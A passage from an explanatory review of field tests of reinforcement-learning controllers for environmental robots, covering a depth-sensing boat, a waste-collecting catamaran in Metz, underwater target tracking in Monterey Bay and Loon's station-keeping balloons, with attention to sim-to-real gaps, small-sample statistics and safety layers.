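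Results from one configuration are also weak evidence because these methods are sensitive to their settings. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), another benchmark, a high starting value for λ makes exploration safer but can prevent the agent from completing its task. λ oscillates if it changes too quickly, and training suffers if it changes too slowly. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports this sensitivity for an off-policy Lagrangian method on a simulated car. A stronger comparison would try several settings and include a method that corrects the cost estimates. Wu and colleagues, for example, train several cost networks, average their estimates, and add a margin that grows as the estimates diverge. This greatly reduced violations during training on their benchmark tasks.

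### Five runs on real water

Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues then tested zero-shot transfer to the real boat, which reached four of five random targets. In the remaining run it broke the depth limit, which they attribute to fluctuations in the depth sensor's sampling rate. The Raspberry Pi was also too slow to issue commands at a steady rate, which sometimes made the steering worse. Messages arrived with delays that the simulator had not included.

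Irregular soundings can make the program miscalculate the slope of the bed even if every sounding is accurate. Suppose the boat moves at 1 m/s over a bed that rises by 0.2 m per metre, and the program is designed to receive a new sounding every second. If one arrives late and the program reuses the old value, it calculates a slope of zero and models the bed ahead of the boat as flat. When the next sounding arrives, the depth appears to have dropped by 0.4 m within a metre, twice the true slope. The boat also had no inertial sensor, so the accelerations that the policy takes as input must have come from another source. If the program calculated them from successive positions, irregular timing would have distorted them too.

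Simulators often hide these faults. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many of them pause while the policy calculates its next action, whereas a real boat keeps moving. If half a second passes between a sounding and the thrusters' response, a boat at 1 m/s has travelled half a metre. A constant delay of this kind is called latency, and variation in the delay is called jitter. Smoothing the sensor data doesn't correct jitter and adds its own delay. The book recommends measuring both latency and jitter on the robot and reproducing them in the simulator.

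Aljalbout and colleagues also recommend matching the control rate and the rest of the software between simulator and robot. They note that real robots often slow to a safe stop when messages are missing for too long, but simulators almost never include this behaviour. A similar rule for missing soundings could protect the boat if the policy has encountered such stops in training. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues plan to add domain randomization and adaptation.

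Four successes in five runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 28 to 99 per cent for the true success rate. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) illustrates a Bayesian alternative that initially treats every success rate as equally likely. Applied to this trial, it gives an 11 per cent chance that the true rate is below one half. Both calculations assume independent runs, but *Physical AI* notes that robot trials can be correlated when they share a setup or an operator.

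The trial also cannot show that the depth map helps on real water, because the boat did not run the policy that lacks one. At its simulated success rate of 54.52 per cent, that policy would still reach at least four of five targets in about a quarter of such trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the simulated difference between the two policies, a field test would need about 74 runs of each.

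## Field tests of boats that collect floating waste

The depth-sensing boat made only five runs on real water. Cédric Pradalier's group in Metz, France, has tested a different boat in 210 field runs under 14 sets of conditions. This boat collects floating plastic bottles by driving over them and catching them in a net between its two hulls. It only has to pass close enough to a bottle and doesn't need to stop. As the net fills, the boat gets heavier and harder to push through the water and may pull to one side, but it has no sensor to measure the load.

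In 2024 the group released a framework for training boats to collect floating waste and reported preliminary field experiments. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues, 2025) then tested a trained policy with an uneven load and compared it with a conventional controller. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) tested more disturbances and added a camera.

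All the field tests used a Kingfisher, a catamaran 1.35 m long that weighs about 36 kg and has one thruster on each hull. Its satellite receiver and motion sensor give its position to 2 cm and its heading to half a degree, so the results may not carry over to a boat with ordinary satellite positioning. The policy receives the boat's forward speed, sideways speed and turn rate, and the distance and direction of the goal. It outputs a command between −1 and 1 for each thruster, whereas on the Verona group's lake-sampling boat a conventional controller converts speeds into thrust.

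### Fitting the simulator to the boat

The simulator calculates the boat's motion from the thrust, the drag of the water, buoyancy and outside forces such as wind. It runs thousands of simulated boats in parallel on a graphics card, so training takes about ten minutes. The simulated boat behaves like the real one only if the numbers in its equations of motion are right. Finding these numbers from measurements of the real boat is called system identification.

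Batista and colleagues measured thrust with a bollard-pull test, which records the force the thrusters produce at fixed commands while the boat stays in place. They used the measurements to produce a curve that converts commands into newtons. When the propeller blades broke, they had to install redesigned, 3D-printed ones and repeat the test, because the old curve no longer applied.

Drag is harder to measure because it depends on speed. In *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID*, Sheltraw, Lazouski and colleagues (2026) describe measuring it on another small catamaran, the BlueBoat, by cutting the thrust and recording how quickly the boat slows down. Using the Kingfisher's numbers as an example, a 36 kg boat that slows at 0.48 m/s² while coasting at 1 m/s experiences about 17 N of drag. If it slows at 0.12 m/s² while coasting at 0.5 m/s, the drag is about 4.3 N. Halving the speed cuts the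 drag to a quarter, so drag grows with the square of speed. The Kingfisher simulator calculates drag for forward motion as 17.26 × speed².

The Kingfisher's two coefficients for sideways drag look less reliable. Both are 99.99, which seems more like the upper limit of a fitting program than a measurement. The real boat may therefore resist sideways drift more strongly than the simulated one.

Before testing on the water, the group also ran its policies in Gazebo, a second simulator with independent physics. A policy that exploits an error in the first simulator's physics will probably do worse in the second. But both simulators use the same measured coefficients, so this check cannot reveal errors in them.

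Sheltraw and colleagues replayed recorded thruster commands in their simulator and used a search program to adjust nine parameters so that the simulated boat followed the recorded tracks as closely as possible. A policy trained with the adjusted values held the real boat in place on a river with an average error of 0.39 m, compared with 1.07 m for a policy trained with the original measurements. For path following, the two policies' average errors were almost equal, at 0.417 and 0.423 m. The averages come from only four runs per policy for holding position and three for path following.

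The search program could change each parameter by at most 30 per cent, and five of the nine ended up almost exactly at that limit, so the best values probably lay outside the permitted range. The adjusted parameters may also compensate for errors elsewhere in the simulator, in which case they are useful for training but should not be taken as the boat's real properties.

### What the training varied, and by how much

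Because some uncertainty always remains, both Kingfisher studies used domain randomization. The ranges were much narrower in 2026:

| Quantity varied | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear drag on turning | ±100% | fixed |
| Other drag coefficients | ±10% | fixed |
| Thruster force | up to 50% | up to 10% |
| Centre of mass | up to 10 cm | up to 5 cm |
| Outside force | up to 2.5 N | up to 0.3 N |
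| Outside torque | up to 1.0 N·m | up to 0.3 N·m |
| Error in position | up to 3 cm | up to 3 cm |
| Error in heading | up to 1.4° | up to 1.4° |

The drag on turning had the widest range because it was the most uncertain. In the simulator, a boat that turns at r radians per second meets a resisting torque of:

c × r + 17.34 × r²

The measured value of c is 5.83, and the 2025 training varied it between 0 and 11.66. Suppose the policy sends a command that produces a turning torque of 1 N·m. The boat speeds up its turn until the resisting torque is also 1 N·m:

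| c | Steady turn rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8° per second |
| 5.83 | 7.2° per second |
| 11.66 | 4.4° per second |

If the boat holds this command just long enough to turn 90° at the measured value, it will turn 173° at the lowest value and 55° at the highest (ignoring the time it takes to reach a steady turn). A policy that relied on one fixed response would miss its target in most of these simulated boats. The policy being trained receives the actual turn rate at every step, so it can learn to end the turn early when the boat turns quickly.

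Wider ranges are not always better, because the policy has to work for boats very different from the real one. Sheltraw and colleagues compared their usual range of ±10 per cent with a version that widened it to as much as ±30 per cent for the parameters the search program had changed most. On the river, the average path-following error rose from 0.42 to 0.55 m and the error in holding position from 0.39 to 0.64 m. The evidence is weak, since each policy had only three or four runs. The version with wider ranges also varied one thruster parameter by less than 3 per cent, so not every range was wider than usual.

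### An off-centre load and a controller with a model

The conventional controller in the 2025 study uses model predictive control. Twenty times a second, it uses a model of the boat to predict the next three seconds and looks for the thruster commands that bring the boat closest to the target. It applies the first of these commands before recalculating.

Batista and colleagues first compared the learned policy with the predictive controller in the Gazebo simulator, using 399 combinations of goal distance, direction and starting speed for each setting. As they moved the boat's centre of mass sideways by up to 12.5 cm, the learned policy still reached nearly every goal, while the predictive controller's success rate fell sharply.

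On the water, they attached a 4 kg weight about 38 cm to the right of the centre. They also towed a floating net of partly filled bottles from a point 21 cm to the right. The drag of the net pulled the boat off course whenever it accelerated. The averages were:

| Controller | Measure | Normal | With load and net | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Seconds per metre | 1.09 | 1.25 | +14% |
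| Learned | Thruster effort per metre | 28.6 | 36.2 | +27% |
| Learned | Extra distance | 0.25 m | 0.16 m | −35% |
| Predictive | Seconds per metre | 1.18 | 1.35 | +15% |
| Predictive | Thruster effort per metre | 33.5 | 36.5 | +9% |
| Predictive | Extra distance | 0.70 m | 0.78 m | +11% |

(Effort is the sum of the thruster commands, regardless of direction, and is not a measurement of battery use.)

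The learned policy was about 7 per cent faster in both conditions and took a much straighter route. Its route got shorter with the load, which Batista and colleagues attribute to the drag, because a slower boat can start turning towards its goal earlier. But keeping the loaded boat straight took more effort, so the policy's advantage in effort almost disappeared. Batista and colleagues report neither the number of field runs nor the spread of the results, so readers cannot tell which of the smaller differences are due to chance.

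The field test was also much milder than the hardest simulated test. A 4 kg weight at 38 cm moves the centre of mass of a 36 kg boat by only 3.8 cm. This may explain why the predictive controller worked on the water, although the net added another disturbance.

The comparison also favours the learned policy because its training included boats with shifted centres of mass, while the predictive controller used a model of a balanced boat. That model included only drag that grows in proportion to speed. The coefficient for this drag is zero for forward motion in the values listed for the simulators, so unless the researchers fitted it separately, the model had no drag when the boat moved straight ahead. The study did not include any of the existing predictive controllers that adapt to a changing load.

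The predictive controller did better when a goal was nearby but well to one side, which required the boat to turn almost on the spot. The learned policy kept turning too far and could not reach such goals efficiently, while the predictive controller turned slowly or reversed into position. Batista and colleagues also found the predictive controller's behaviour easier to explain and adjust. They got its best results in normal conditions by tuning a few of the model's coefficients, especially the drag on turning. They would have had to retrain the learned policy to make comparable changes.

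### A delay that randomization did not cover

The learned policy had much less trouble with these turns in simulation, and the researchers could not tell from the field data whether the hull or the thrusters caused the difference. The thrusters seemed to respond late, judging by the sound of the propellers. The researchers then used an oscilloscope and found that a microcontroller on the boat limited how fast a command could change, so going from full reverse to full forward took about two seconds.

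If the boat is turning at 20° per second and the policy reverses both thrusters to stop the turn, the thrusters keep pushing in the old direction for about a second, though more and more weakly. The boat can therefore turn about another 20° before they begin to slow it.

The 2025 training had varied the thrusters' force by up to 50 per cent, but the thrusters on all of the thousands of simulated boats responded immediately, so the policy could not learn to allow for the delay. In 2026, the group added the measured limit to both simulators. It also gave the policy its own previous commands as an input, which helps because the thrusters' current force depends on those recent commands.

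### Fourteen conditions on the water

The 2026 study tested 15 goals in each condition, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m and in five directions, once in the Gazebo simulator and once on the water. The goals were programmed positions rather than real bottles, so both sets of runs used the same ones. A run counted as a success if the boat passed within 15 cm of the goal on its first approach. This is stricter than the task requires, since the boat can catch a bottle up to 30 cm from its centre.

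| Disturbance | Successes, simulated | Successes, field | Effort, simulated | Effort, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Position data 0.1 s late | 15 | 15 | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| Training without the command limit | 14 | 11 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| Same, with late position data | 10 | 9 | 60.4 | 64.0 |
| Right thruster 10% weaker | 15 | 15 | 34.6 | 34.8 |
| Right thruster 30% weaker | 15 | 15 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
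| Right thruster 50% weaker | 15 | 14 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Load 10 cm off-centre | 15 | 15 | 35.6 | 41.0 |
| Load 20 cm off-centre | 15 | 15 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| Goal shifted by up to 5 pixels | 15 | 15 | 32.8 | 34.0 |
| Goal shifted by up to 25 pixels | 15 | 15 | 32.7 | 35.1 |
| Goal shifted by up to 50 pixels | 15 | 15 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Moderate combination | 15 | 15 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Strong combination | 15 | 15 | 57.1 | 54.9 |

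(The moderate combination used the weakest thruster fault, load and goal error. The strong one used a thruster 30 per cent weaker, the 20 cm load and the 50-pixel error.)

A separate policy, trained without the command limit, ran in two of the conditions and accounts for 10 of the 11 failures on the water. It used about twice the usual effort and made the boat swing from side to side, with more than 2 radians (about 120°) of unnecessary turning per run. In the other 12 conditions, the boat reached 179 of 180 goals. The remaining failure occurred with the right thruster at half strength, which left it only 1 N in reverse, too little for a sharp clockwise turn. The boat missed the goal but reached it on a later approach.

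Losing half of a thruster's strength is a much larger change than the 10 per cent variation in training, so the policy can handle some faults that it has never experienced. However, with 15 successes in a single condition, the failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The study also tested only one of its five trained policies, chosen arbitrarily after all five had performed similarly in training.

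The boat needed extra effort to be reliable. In the field, the strong combination increased effort by 67 per cent. If battery use rises by the same proportion, a charge that normally lasts for 10 km would last for only about 6 km. The success rate does not reflect this, so an operator would have to monitor the battery to make sure the boat can get back.

Effort also differed most between the simulator and the water, particularly in the tests with loads, but the loads were not equivalent. In Gazebo, Batista and colleagues moved the boat's centre of mass by 10 or 20 cm and increased the forward drag by 50 or 100 per cent. On the water, they attached 5.2 kg at 10 or 20 cm from the centre, which moves the centre of mass by only 1.3 or 2.5 cm. The difference in effort therefore reflects both errors in the simulator and the difference between the disturbances.

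The published gap for each condition is the difference between the simulated and field averages. If the boat used more effort than predicted for one goal and less for another, the errors would cancel out, so the gap for individual runs could be larger.

### Finding bottles with a camera

In the final trials, the boat had to find real bottles. Its camera measures the polarisation of light, which the software uses to suppress reflections from the water. A neural network then marks each bottle in the image, and the program calculates where the line of sight through that mark meets the water surface. The policy receives only the position of a single goal, not the image.

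This calculation assumes that the camera points down at a fixed angle, but the boat pitched by up to 2° either way. At long range, the line of sight meets the water at a shallow angle, so a small tilt causes a large error in the estimated position. Combined with image errors of up to 10 pixels, the pitching could shift the estimated position of a bottle 6 m away by about 1 m. Within 2 m, the error fell below 10 cm. The boat corrected its course as it approached, which explains why even 50-pixel errors had so little effect in the earlier test.

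Processing an image took about a quarter of a second, mostly to remove the reflections. If the boat turns at 0.3 radians per second, it turns 0.075 radians in that time, and a bottle 6 m away would appear about 45 cm to one side of its true position. To avoid this error, the program records when the camera took the image and uses the boat's position at that moment to place the bottle on a fixed map. It then works out the bottle's direction from the boat's current position. The method assumes that the bottle stays still between images, which the system processes twice a second. The depth-sensing boat had no such correction for the timing faults on its small computer.

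The boat searched two areas, of 5 × 10 m and 15 × 30 m, along parallel lines 5 m apart. When the camera detected a bottle close enough to the next point on the route, the boat turned aside to collect it. In four field runs that used programmed target positions instead of the camera, it reached all 20 targets. In five runs with the camera, it collected 35 of 40 bottles by itself, and a person steered it to the other five, which had drifted out of the permitted area.

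The main weakness was the rule for choosing the next goal, which had almost no memory and always picked the nearest suitable detection. With several bottles in view, the goal could switch repeatedly between them. When the boat turned towards one bottle, another could leave the camera's view, and the program soon discarded the detection. The boat then had to continue along its route, and sometimes restart it, until the bottle happened to come back into view. Errors in the estimated position could also make a bottle seem close enough to the route for a detour and, a moment later, too far away. The policy steered towards whatever goal it received, so these changes led to detours even though the steering worked.

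Sun glare, low contrast and long range caused the detector to miss some bottles. The 14 conditions did not cover such failures, because they shifted the goal but never removed it or added a false one. The group trained its detector only on plastic bottles, so it would probably miss more targets with real waste. The camera trials all took place on one day, in similar weather.

### What kept the trials safe

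The trials measured whether the boat reached its goals but did not test whether it could stay out of a forbidden area. Batista and colleagues chose test areas without obstacles. The policy cannot avoid obstacles because it receives no information about them, and the system did not use the boat's laser scanner. No safety filter checked the policy's commands.

The only limit in the policy's training that resembles a safety constraint is on speed. In 2026, the reward penalized the boat for going backwards or exceeding 0.6 m/s. The boat lost 0.63 points per step at 0.7 m/s and gained 10 points for reaching the goal. It averaged about 0.53 m/s in the undisturbed field runs, but the study does not report its top speed or how often it exceeded the limit.

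People provided the other protection by starting, stopping and monitoring the runs over Wi-Fi, and they could take over by remote control. In the five camera runs, they steered for about 7 minutes, compared with 66 minutes of autonomous operation, to bring the boat back to shore for unloading and to fetch bottles that had drifted away. The rule for detours kept the boat's goals near the planned route, but it did not check whether the boat itself had left the area.

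A boat on open water also keeps moving after its thrusters stop. When the researchers let their boat drift for seven minutes to measure the wind and current, it reached 0.29 m/s. At that speed, it would cross the 15 m width of the larger area in under a minute. An operator who stops the thrusters near rocks therefore also needs to be able to steer the boat away.

The study's success measure hides other risks. A boat that swings towards the bank and then passes within 15 cm of its goal counts the same as one that goes straight there. Eleven of the 15 field runs without the command limit in training counted as successes despite the unnecessary turning. The measurements also end when the boat first passes the goal, so they exclude the loop it makes after a miss. Near a jetty, that loop could be the most dangerous part of the run. To test safety, the researchers could mark a forbidden zone beside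 the route, record the boat's closest approach to it over the whole run, and repeat this with the same faults and loads.

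## Longer trials at sea and in the stratosphere

The waste-collecting boat in Metz steered itself for 66 minutes in its camera trials. Two older projects tested learned controllers for much longer. One, with more than 15 hours of experiments at sea, used a controller to guide a surface vehicle that tracked underwater targets. In the other, a controller kept balloons near a fixed point over the Pacific for nearly 3,000 flight hours. The balloons belonged to Loon, a company that provided internet access from the stratosphere. They did no environmental monitoring, but few learned controllers of any kind have had such a long field test.

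### Finding a target from its distance

Satellite positioning doesn't work under water because radio signals fade quickly. A vehicle at the surface can instead use sound to measure its distance to an acoustic modem on the target. This is much cheaper than mooring a network of beacons on the seabed, but each measurement gives a distance without a direction.

Suppose the target is known to be 200 m deep and the measured distance is 539 m. The horizontal distance is then √(539² − 200²) ≈ 500 m, so the target could be anywhere on a circle of that radius. If the vehicle travels 300 m east and now finds a horizontal distance of 400 m, the target's position (x, y) must satisfy two equations:

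x² + y² = 500²

(x − 300)² + y² = 400²

Subtracting the second from the first gives x = 300, but y can be either 400 or −400, so the target may be north or south of the vehicle's track. Travelling another 300 m east won't show which, because every point on a straight track is equally far from both candidates. If the vehicle instead turns and measures from (600, 300), the horizontal distance will be about 316 m if the target is to the north and 762 m if it is to the south.

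The path also affects how much measurement errors matter. At a horizontal distance of 50 m from this target, a 1 m error in the measured distance causes an error of about 4 m in the horizontal distance. At 283 m, it causes an error of only 1.2 m. A wrong value for the speed of sound makes the measured distances all too long or all too short, but these errors largely cancel if the vehicle measures from all sides.

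For a stationary target, a good path is therefore a circle centred above it, with a radius of at least √2 times its depth. However, the measurements may not cover the whole circle. If the program uses only the latest 30, taken 30 m apart, they cover 900 m of track, about half the circumference of a circle with a radius of 283 m. For a moving target, the best path is much harder to calculate, which is the main reason to try learning it. Masmitjà Rusiñol, Gomáriz Castro and colleagues had already developed range-only localization for the Wave Glider, a wave-driven surface vehicle.

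### Learning when to turn

Masmitja, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning path planning approach for range-only underwater target localization*, first trained a simulated agent on the stationary case. The agent chooses only how much to change the vehicle's heading, once every 30 seconds, while the vehicle travels at a constant 1 m/s. It receives the vehicle's position and velocity, the latest horizontal distance to the target, and the target's estimated position relative to the vehicle. A separate program calculates that estimate by least squares, using equations like those above. The vehicle's ordinary control system then steers to the chosen heading, so the same policy can run on different vehicles.

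At each step, the agent earns 1 point for being within 300 m of the estimated target and another if the estimate's error is below a threshold. Outside these limits, it receives a very small reward or penalty that depends on the distance or the error. The simulator can calculate the error because it has the target's true position.

The threshold strongly affected the path the agent learned. With a threshold of zero, the agent could never earn the second point. Cutting the error from 10 m to 1 m increased its reward by only 0.00009 points per step, so one agent learned to circle beside the target, where its estimates were poor. With a threshold of 1 m, an agent circled around the target but off-centre. With 0.3 m, an agent trained with soft actor-critic, the algorithm also used for the depth-sensing boat, learned the nearly centred circle that is best in theory. Agents trained on deeper targets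 learned to make wider circles.

Masmitja and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials comparing the learned policy with a hand-designed path that goes straight to the target's estimated position and then circles it. At the start, the learned policy's error was 17 per cent lower because it weaved from side to side on its way to the target, which avoided taking measurements along a straight line. The reported probability of improvement at this stage was 0.61, so the hand-designed path would still do better in roughly four out of ten comparisons. By the end, the two errors were similar.

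The comparison shows that weaving helps, but not that it requires a learned policy. An engineer could add a zigzag to the straight approach in a few lines of code, and Masmitja and colleagues did not test such a path.

### From the simulator to Monterey Bay

The group then tested its policies at sea. CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence methods for Underwater target Tracking*, the project's report to the European Union, lists two sets of trials. A Wave Glider located a stationary docking station and a moving underwater vehicle in Monterey Bay, California. Sparus II, a torpedo-shaped vehicle, located an acoustic modem in the harbour of Sant Feliu in Catalonia, showing that the method could work on a second, very different vehicle.

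Some of the vehicles had computers too weak to run standard machine-learning software, so the researchers rewrote the network using basic mathematical operations. CORDIS's *New algorithms enable the use of adaptive autonomous underwater vehicles* reports that the surface vehicle followed the underwater one for several hours and more than 2.5 km. *Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Underwater Target Tracking*, the data record for the group's 2023 *Science Robotics* study, reports more than 15 hours for the field experiments as a whole.

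The project report also says that the learned policy did better than traditional methods early in tracking, but it gives no error figures for the sea trials. The 17 per cent improvement comes from simulations with a stationary target. Measuring the improvement at sea would require repeated runs of both paths in similar conditions, with an independent record of the target's position.

The targets in the trials also carried modems, and the simulated agent knew the target's depth. The project's long-term aim was to track animals, but an animal with an acoustic tag may dive or swim away, and its depth may be unknown. The project's report describes the sea trials as a proof of concept.

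The policy described in the simulation study is designed so that it cannot stop or slow the vehicle. It receives no information about ships or shallow water, and its model of the vehicle's motion leaves out currents. The reward function subtracts 100 points for straying too far from the target but only 1 point for coming too close, half of what the agent can earn in one good step. The conventional control system keeps the vehicle on its heading, but neither the simulation study nor the project's reports describe automatic collision avoidance. Other onboard systems or the people supervising the trial would have had to keep the vehicle away from ships.

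The researchers next planned to coordinate several vehicles, according to UPC's press release *Reinforcement learning helps underwater robots to locate and track objects*. Within the project, they developed a learning method for such teams. Other work has also been slow to reach sea trials. *Task-Semantic Graph-Driven Distributed Agent Networking for Underwater Target Tracking* (2026) trains a team of underwater vehicles to follow a target, but only in simulation, and lists field tests as future work.

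### Steering a balloon by its altitude

Loon's balloons floated at about twice the cruising altitude of a passenger plane, where winds at different heights often blow in different directions. They had no propellers and steered by moving up or down into a more useful wind. Their task, called station-keeping, was to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground. The controller could move the balloon up, move it down or keep it at the same altitude.

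Suppose a balloon is 30 km east of its station in a wind that carries it east at 4 m/s. If it stays at this altitude, it will leave the area in about 83 minutes. The forecast gives a westward wind of 6 m/s above the balloon and one of 3 m/s below it. The faster wind would bring it back over the station sooner, but would carry it out the western side of the area after 3.7 hours. In the slower wind, it could stay inside for 7.4 hours.

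Reaching the slower wind takes more energy, however. The balloon descends by pumping outside air into its envelope, which makes it heavier, and climbs by releasing that air, which takes almost no energy. Solar panels power the pump by day, but at night it runs on a battery that also supplies the communications equipment. If a controller uses too much power in the evening, the balloon may be unable to descend before dawn. Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, describe how learned agents have solved this problem by descending in the afternoon, while solar power is available. The balloon can then climb during the night without using the pump.

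The forecast may also be wrong, and the balloon can measure the wind only where it is. A Gaussian process uses these measurements to correct the forecast at other altitudes. If the forecast at the balloon's altitude was 2 m/s eastward and the measured wind is 4 m/s eastward, the forecast error is 2 m/s. If errors there and at the lower altitude have a correlation of 0.6, the expected error at the lower altitude is 1.2 m/s, which reduces the predicted westward wind from 3 to 1.8 m/s. The standard deviation of the forecast error at the lower altitude is still 80 per cent of what it was, so the wind there may be quite different from the corrected forecast.

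### Training winds with built-in forecast errors

The Balloon Learning Environment is a public simulator that Greaves and Castro released with data and controllers from the Loon research. A controller trained with perfect forecasts would not learn to handle bad ones, so the simulator creates two versions of the wind. A neural network trained on historical weather data generates a realistic wind field as the forecast. The simulator then adds smoothly varying random noise to produce the "true" wind that moves the balloon. The controller receives the forecast, the wind at its own altitude and a measure of the uncertainty.

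This resembles domain randomization, except that the controller also receives the incorrect forecast and can learn how much to rely on it. But the noise has to resemble real forecast errors. If real errors last for days and the simulated ones disappear within hours, the controller will learn to wait for an improvement that doesn't come.

Loon trained the original controller in its own, more detailed simulator, using a form of deep Q-learning that estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. Candido (2020) reports in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the training data covered tens of millions of simulated flight hours. According to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), training ran for more than a month on many computers.

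### Thirty-nine days over the Pacific

Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had spent years tuning StationSeeker, the hand-designed controller that the learned one was meant to replace. In July 2019, Loon flew two balloons over Peru, one with each controller. Both flew without human intervention, and the learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target location throughout the test.

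Because one balloon can have better winds than another, Loon then ran a longer comparison over the Pacific with a newer learned controller, Perciatelli44. Over 39 days, Perciatelli44 guided balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours, an average of about three balloons at a time. It kept them within 50 km of the target more often than StationSeeker did and used less power.

The StationSeeker controller headed quickly for the centre, often overshot and had to come back, whereas Perciatelli44 approached more slowly and often let the balloon drift as long as it stayed inside the area. Drifting suits the task because a balloon 49 km from the station counts the same as one directly above it, but it leaves less room for error near the edge, where an unexpected wind could soon push the balloon out.

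Loon chose a location where StationSeeker was known to perform very well, so the site did not favour the learned controller. However, Candido gives no percentages for the two controllers. Balloons in the same region also share much of the same weather, so 125 balloon-days provide less information than 125 independent days. Even if no balloon had a critical failure, which Candido does not state, the true rate could be as high as one every 42 balloon-days, at 95 per cent confidence. Loon's balloons typically stayed up for hundreds of days.

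Loon then began using the learned controller in its normal operations, and Candido reports that the transition was quick and smooth. The company closed in 2021, before it could collect years of evidence from a working fleet.

### Fixed limits on power, altitude and pressure

Candido says that Loon wrapped the learned network in a "safety assurance layer" but doesn't describe its rules. The public simulator, the Balloon Learning Environment, has a layer of this kind. Its documentation lists three causes of critical failure: the balloon can run out of power, fly too low, or have a superpressure (the pressure inside the envelope minus the pressure outside) that is too high or too low.

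*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the power rule. When the battery falls below 2.5 per cent of capacity, the layer blocks the pump until the charge is back above 5 per cent. For a 3,000 watt-hour battery, the thresholds would be 75 and 150 watt-hours. A pump that draws 195 watts would use the last 75 watt-hours in 23 minutes, even if nothing else drew power. The gap between the thresholds also keeps the pump from switching on and off repeatedly as the battery starts to recharge.

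While the pump is blocked, the balloon can still release air and climb away from the lower altitude limit. The simulator's altitude range is 15.4 to 19.1 km. Pressure is harder to manage. Once the envelope has stretched fully, extra air or heat from the sun raises the pressure inside instead of the volume. If the pressure gets too low, the envelope may collapse.

These limits can conflict. A balloon that has sunk too low must release air to climb, but this also lowers its superpressure. If its superpressure is close to the minimum, neither releasing air nor staying low is safe. According to the documentation, the layer protects only partially against each failure, and critical failures can still happen in extreme conditions.

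Like the censoring on Lake Ypacaraí, the layer blocks forbidden commands outright. But its power rule takes effect only when the battery is almost empty, and by then the balloon may be stuck in a bad wind until morning.

The learned controller, Perciatelli44, also relied on the layer regularly, even though its reward includes a term for using power safely. Pasetsky and colleagues counted an average of 22 power violations per flight in 10,000 simulated two-day flights. If each violation is one of the simulator's three-minute steps, the layer blocked the pump for just over an hour per flight.

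How well the layer works also depends on the controller it protects. Pasetsky and colleagues tried a planning method that tests many random sequences of actions, and 92 of its 1,000 flights ended early because the envelope pressure got too high. None of Perciatelli44's flights ended early. When a controller is safe with the layer, much of that safety may therefore come from the controller's own behaviour, so a replacement needs testing even if the layer stays the same.

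### A planner that did better in simulation

The Pacific test compared Perciatelli44 only with StationSeeker, which followed hand-written rules and did not plan far ahead. Pasetsky and colleagues set out to compare a learned controller with one that plans further ahead. Their planner uses model predictive control, like the conventional controller on the waste-collecting boat, and works from the same corrected forecast as Perciatelli44. Every 72 minutes, it starts from a range of plans for the next 12 hours and improves the best one step by step. It penalizes distance from the station and any plan that runs the battery down to about 10 per cent, which is well above the safety layer's threshold.

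| Average over 10,000 simulated flights | Perciatelli44 | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 31.8% | 39.4% |
| Power violations per flight | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Computing time per step | 0.001 s | 0.131 s |

The planner kept the balloon in range for an extra 1.8 hours per day and still beat Perciatelli44 with a much simpler model of the balloon. A balloon that makes a decision every three minutes can easily wait a tenth of a second for a plan, and a computer on the ground can do the planning. This makes it less important that learning saves computation in flight, which Candido had argued it does because most of the computation takes place during training.

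The learned controller, Perciatelli44, handled very poor forecasts better than the planner did. When the researchers roughly tripled the usual forecast noise, the planner lost its advantage. The planner treats the corrected forecast as exact, even though some uncertainty remains. Perciatelli44 caps very high wind speeds before they reach its network, which may have helped it.

These results weaken the case for learning, because the Pacific test cannot show whether Loon needed a learned controller or just a better planner. They are still consistent with that test, since the planner has flown only in simulation and StationSeeker was a real, carefully tuned system. Pasetsky and colleagues could not tell whether Perciatelli44's network was too limited or its training had stopped too early, and they suggest training the network to imitate the planner to find out.

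### Newer tests outdoors

Learned balloon controllers have flown since Loon closed, but on a smaller scale. In *Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation*, Jeger and colleagues developed one and tested it on a prototype in six flights at low altitude, where winds vary over shorter distances. Other work has been limited to simulation. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a learned controller for weather balloons with limited gas and ballast that kept them within 50 km of the target for 25 per cent of the simulated flight.

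Recent underwater trials are also short. In *CORL-AUV* (2026), an underwater vehicle followed a U-shaped route in a calm bay in the US Virgin Islands. The route had three 4 m segments, and the researchers ran each of three policies five times, covering about 180 m in total. The policies had trained with different models of the water's drag. The best approach reduced the tracking error by a median of 19 per cent and the control effort by 31 per cent compared with a policy trained on a simple box-shaped model. The vehicle then repeated the pattern at a reef. The trials support using more accurate drag models but provide no evidence about long missions.

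*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* describes a 2026 trial of obstacle avoidance in Marseille harbour. A learned policy steered a real BlueROV2, a small underwater robot on a cable, around obstacles that existed only in a digital copy of the harbour. The vehicle had to cope with real water and real positioning errors, but hitting a virtual obstacle could not damage it. Researchers could use the same arrangement to repeat dangerous situations hundreds of times and count the collisions. They would still have to test separately whether the vehicle can detect a real obstacle, because the digital copy already contains the position of every virtual one.

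## Logical rules that guide a sampling robot and describe its behaviour

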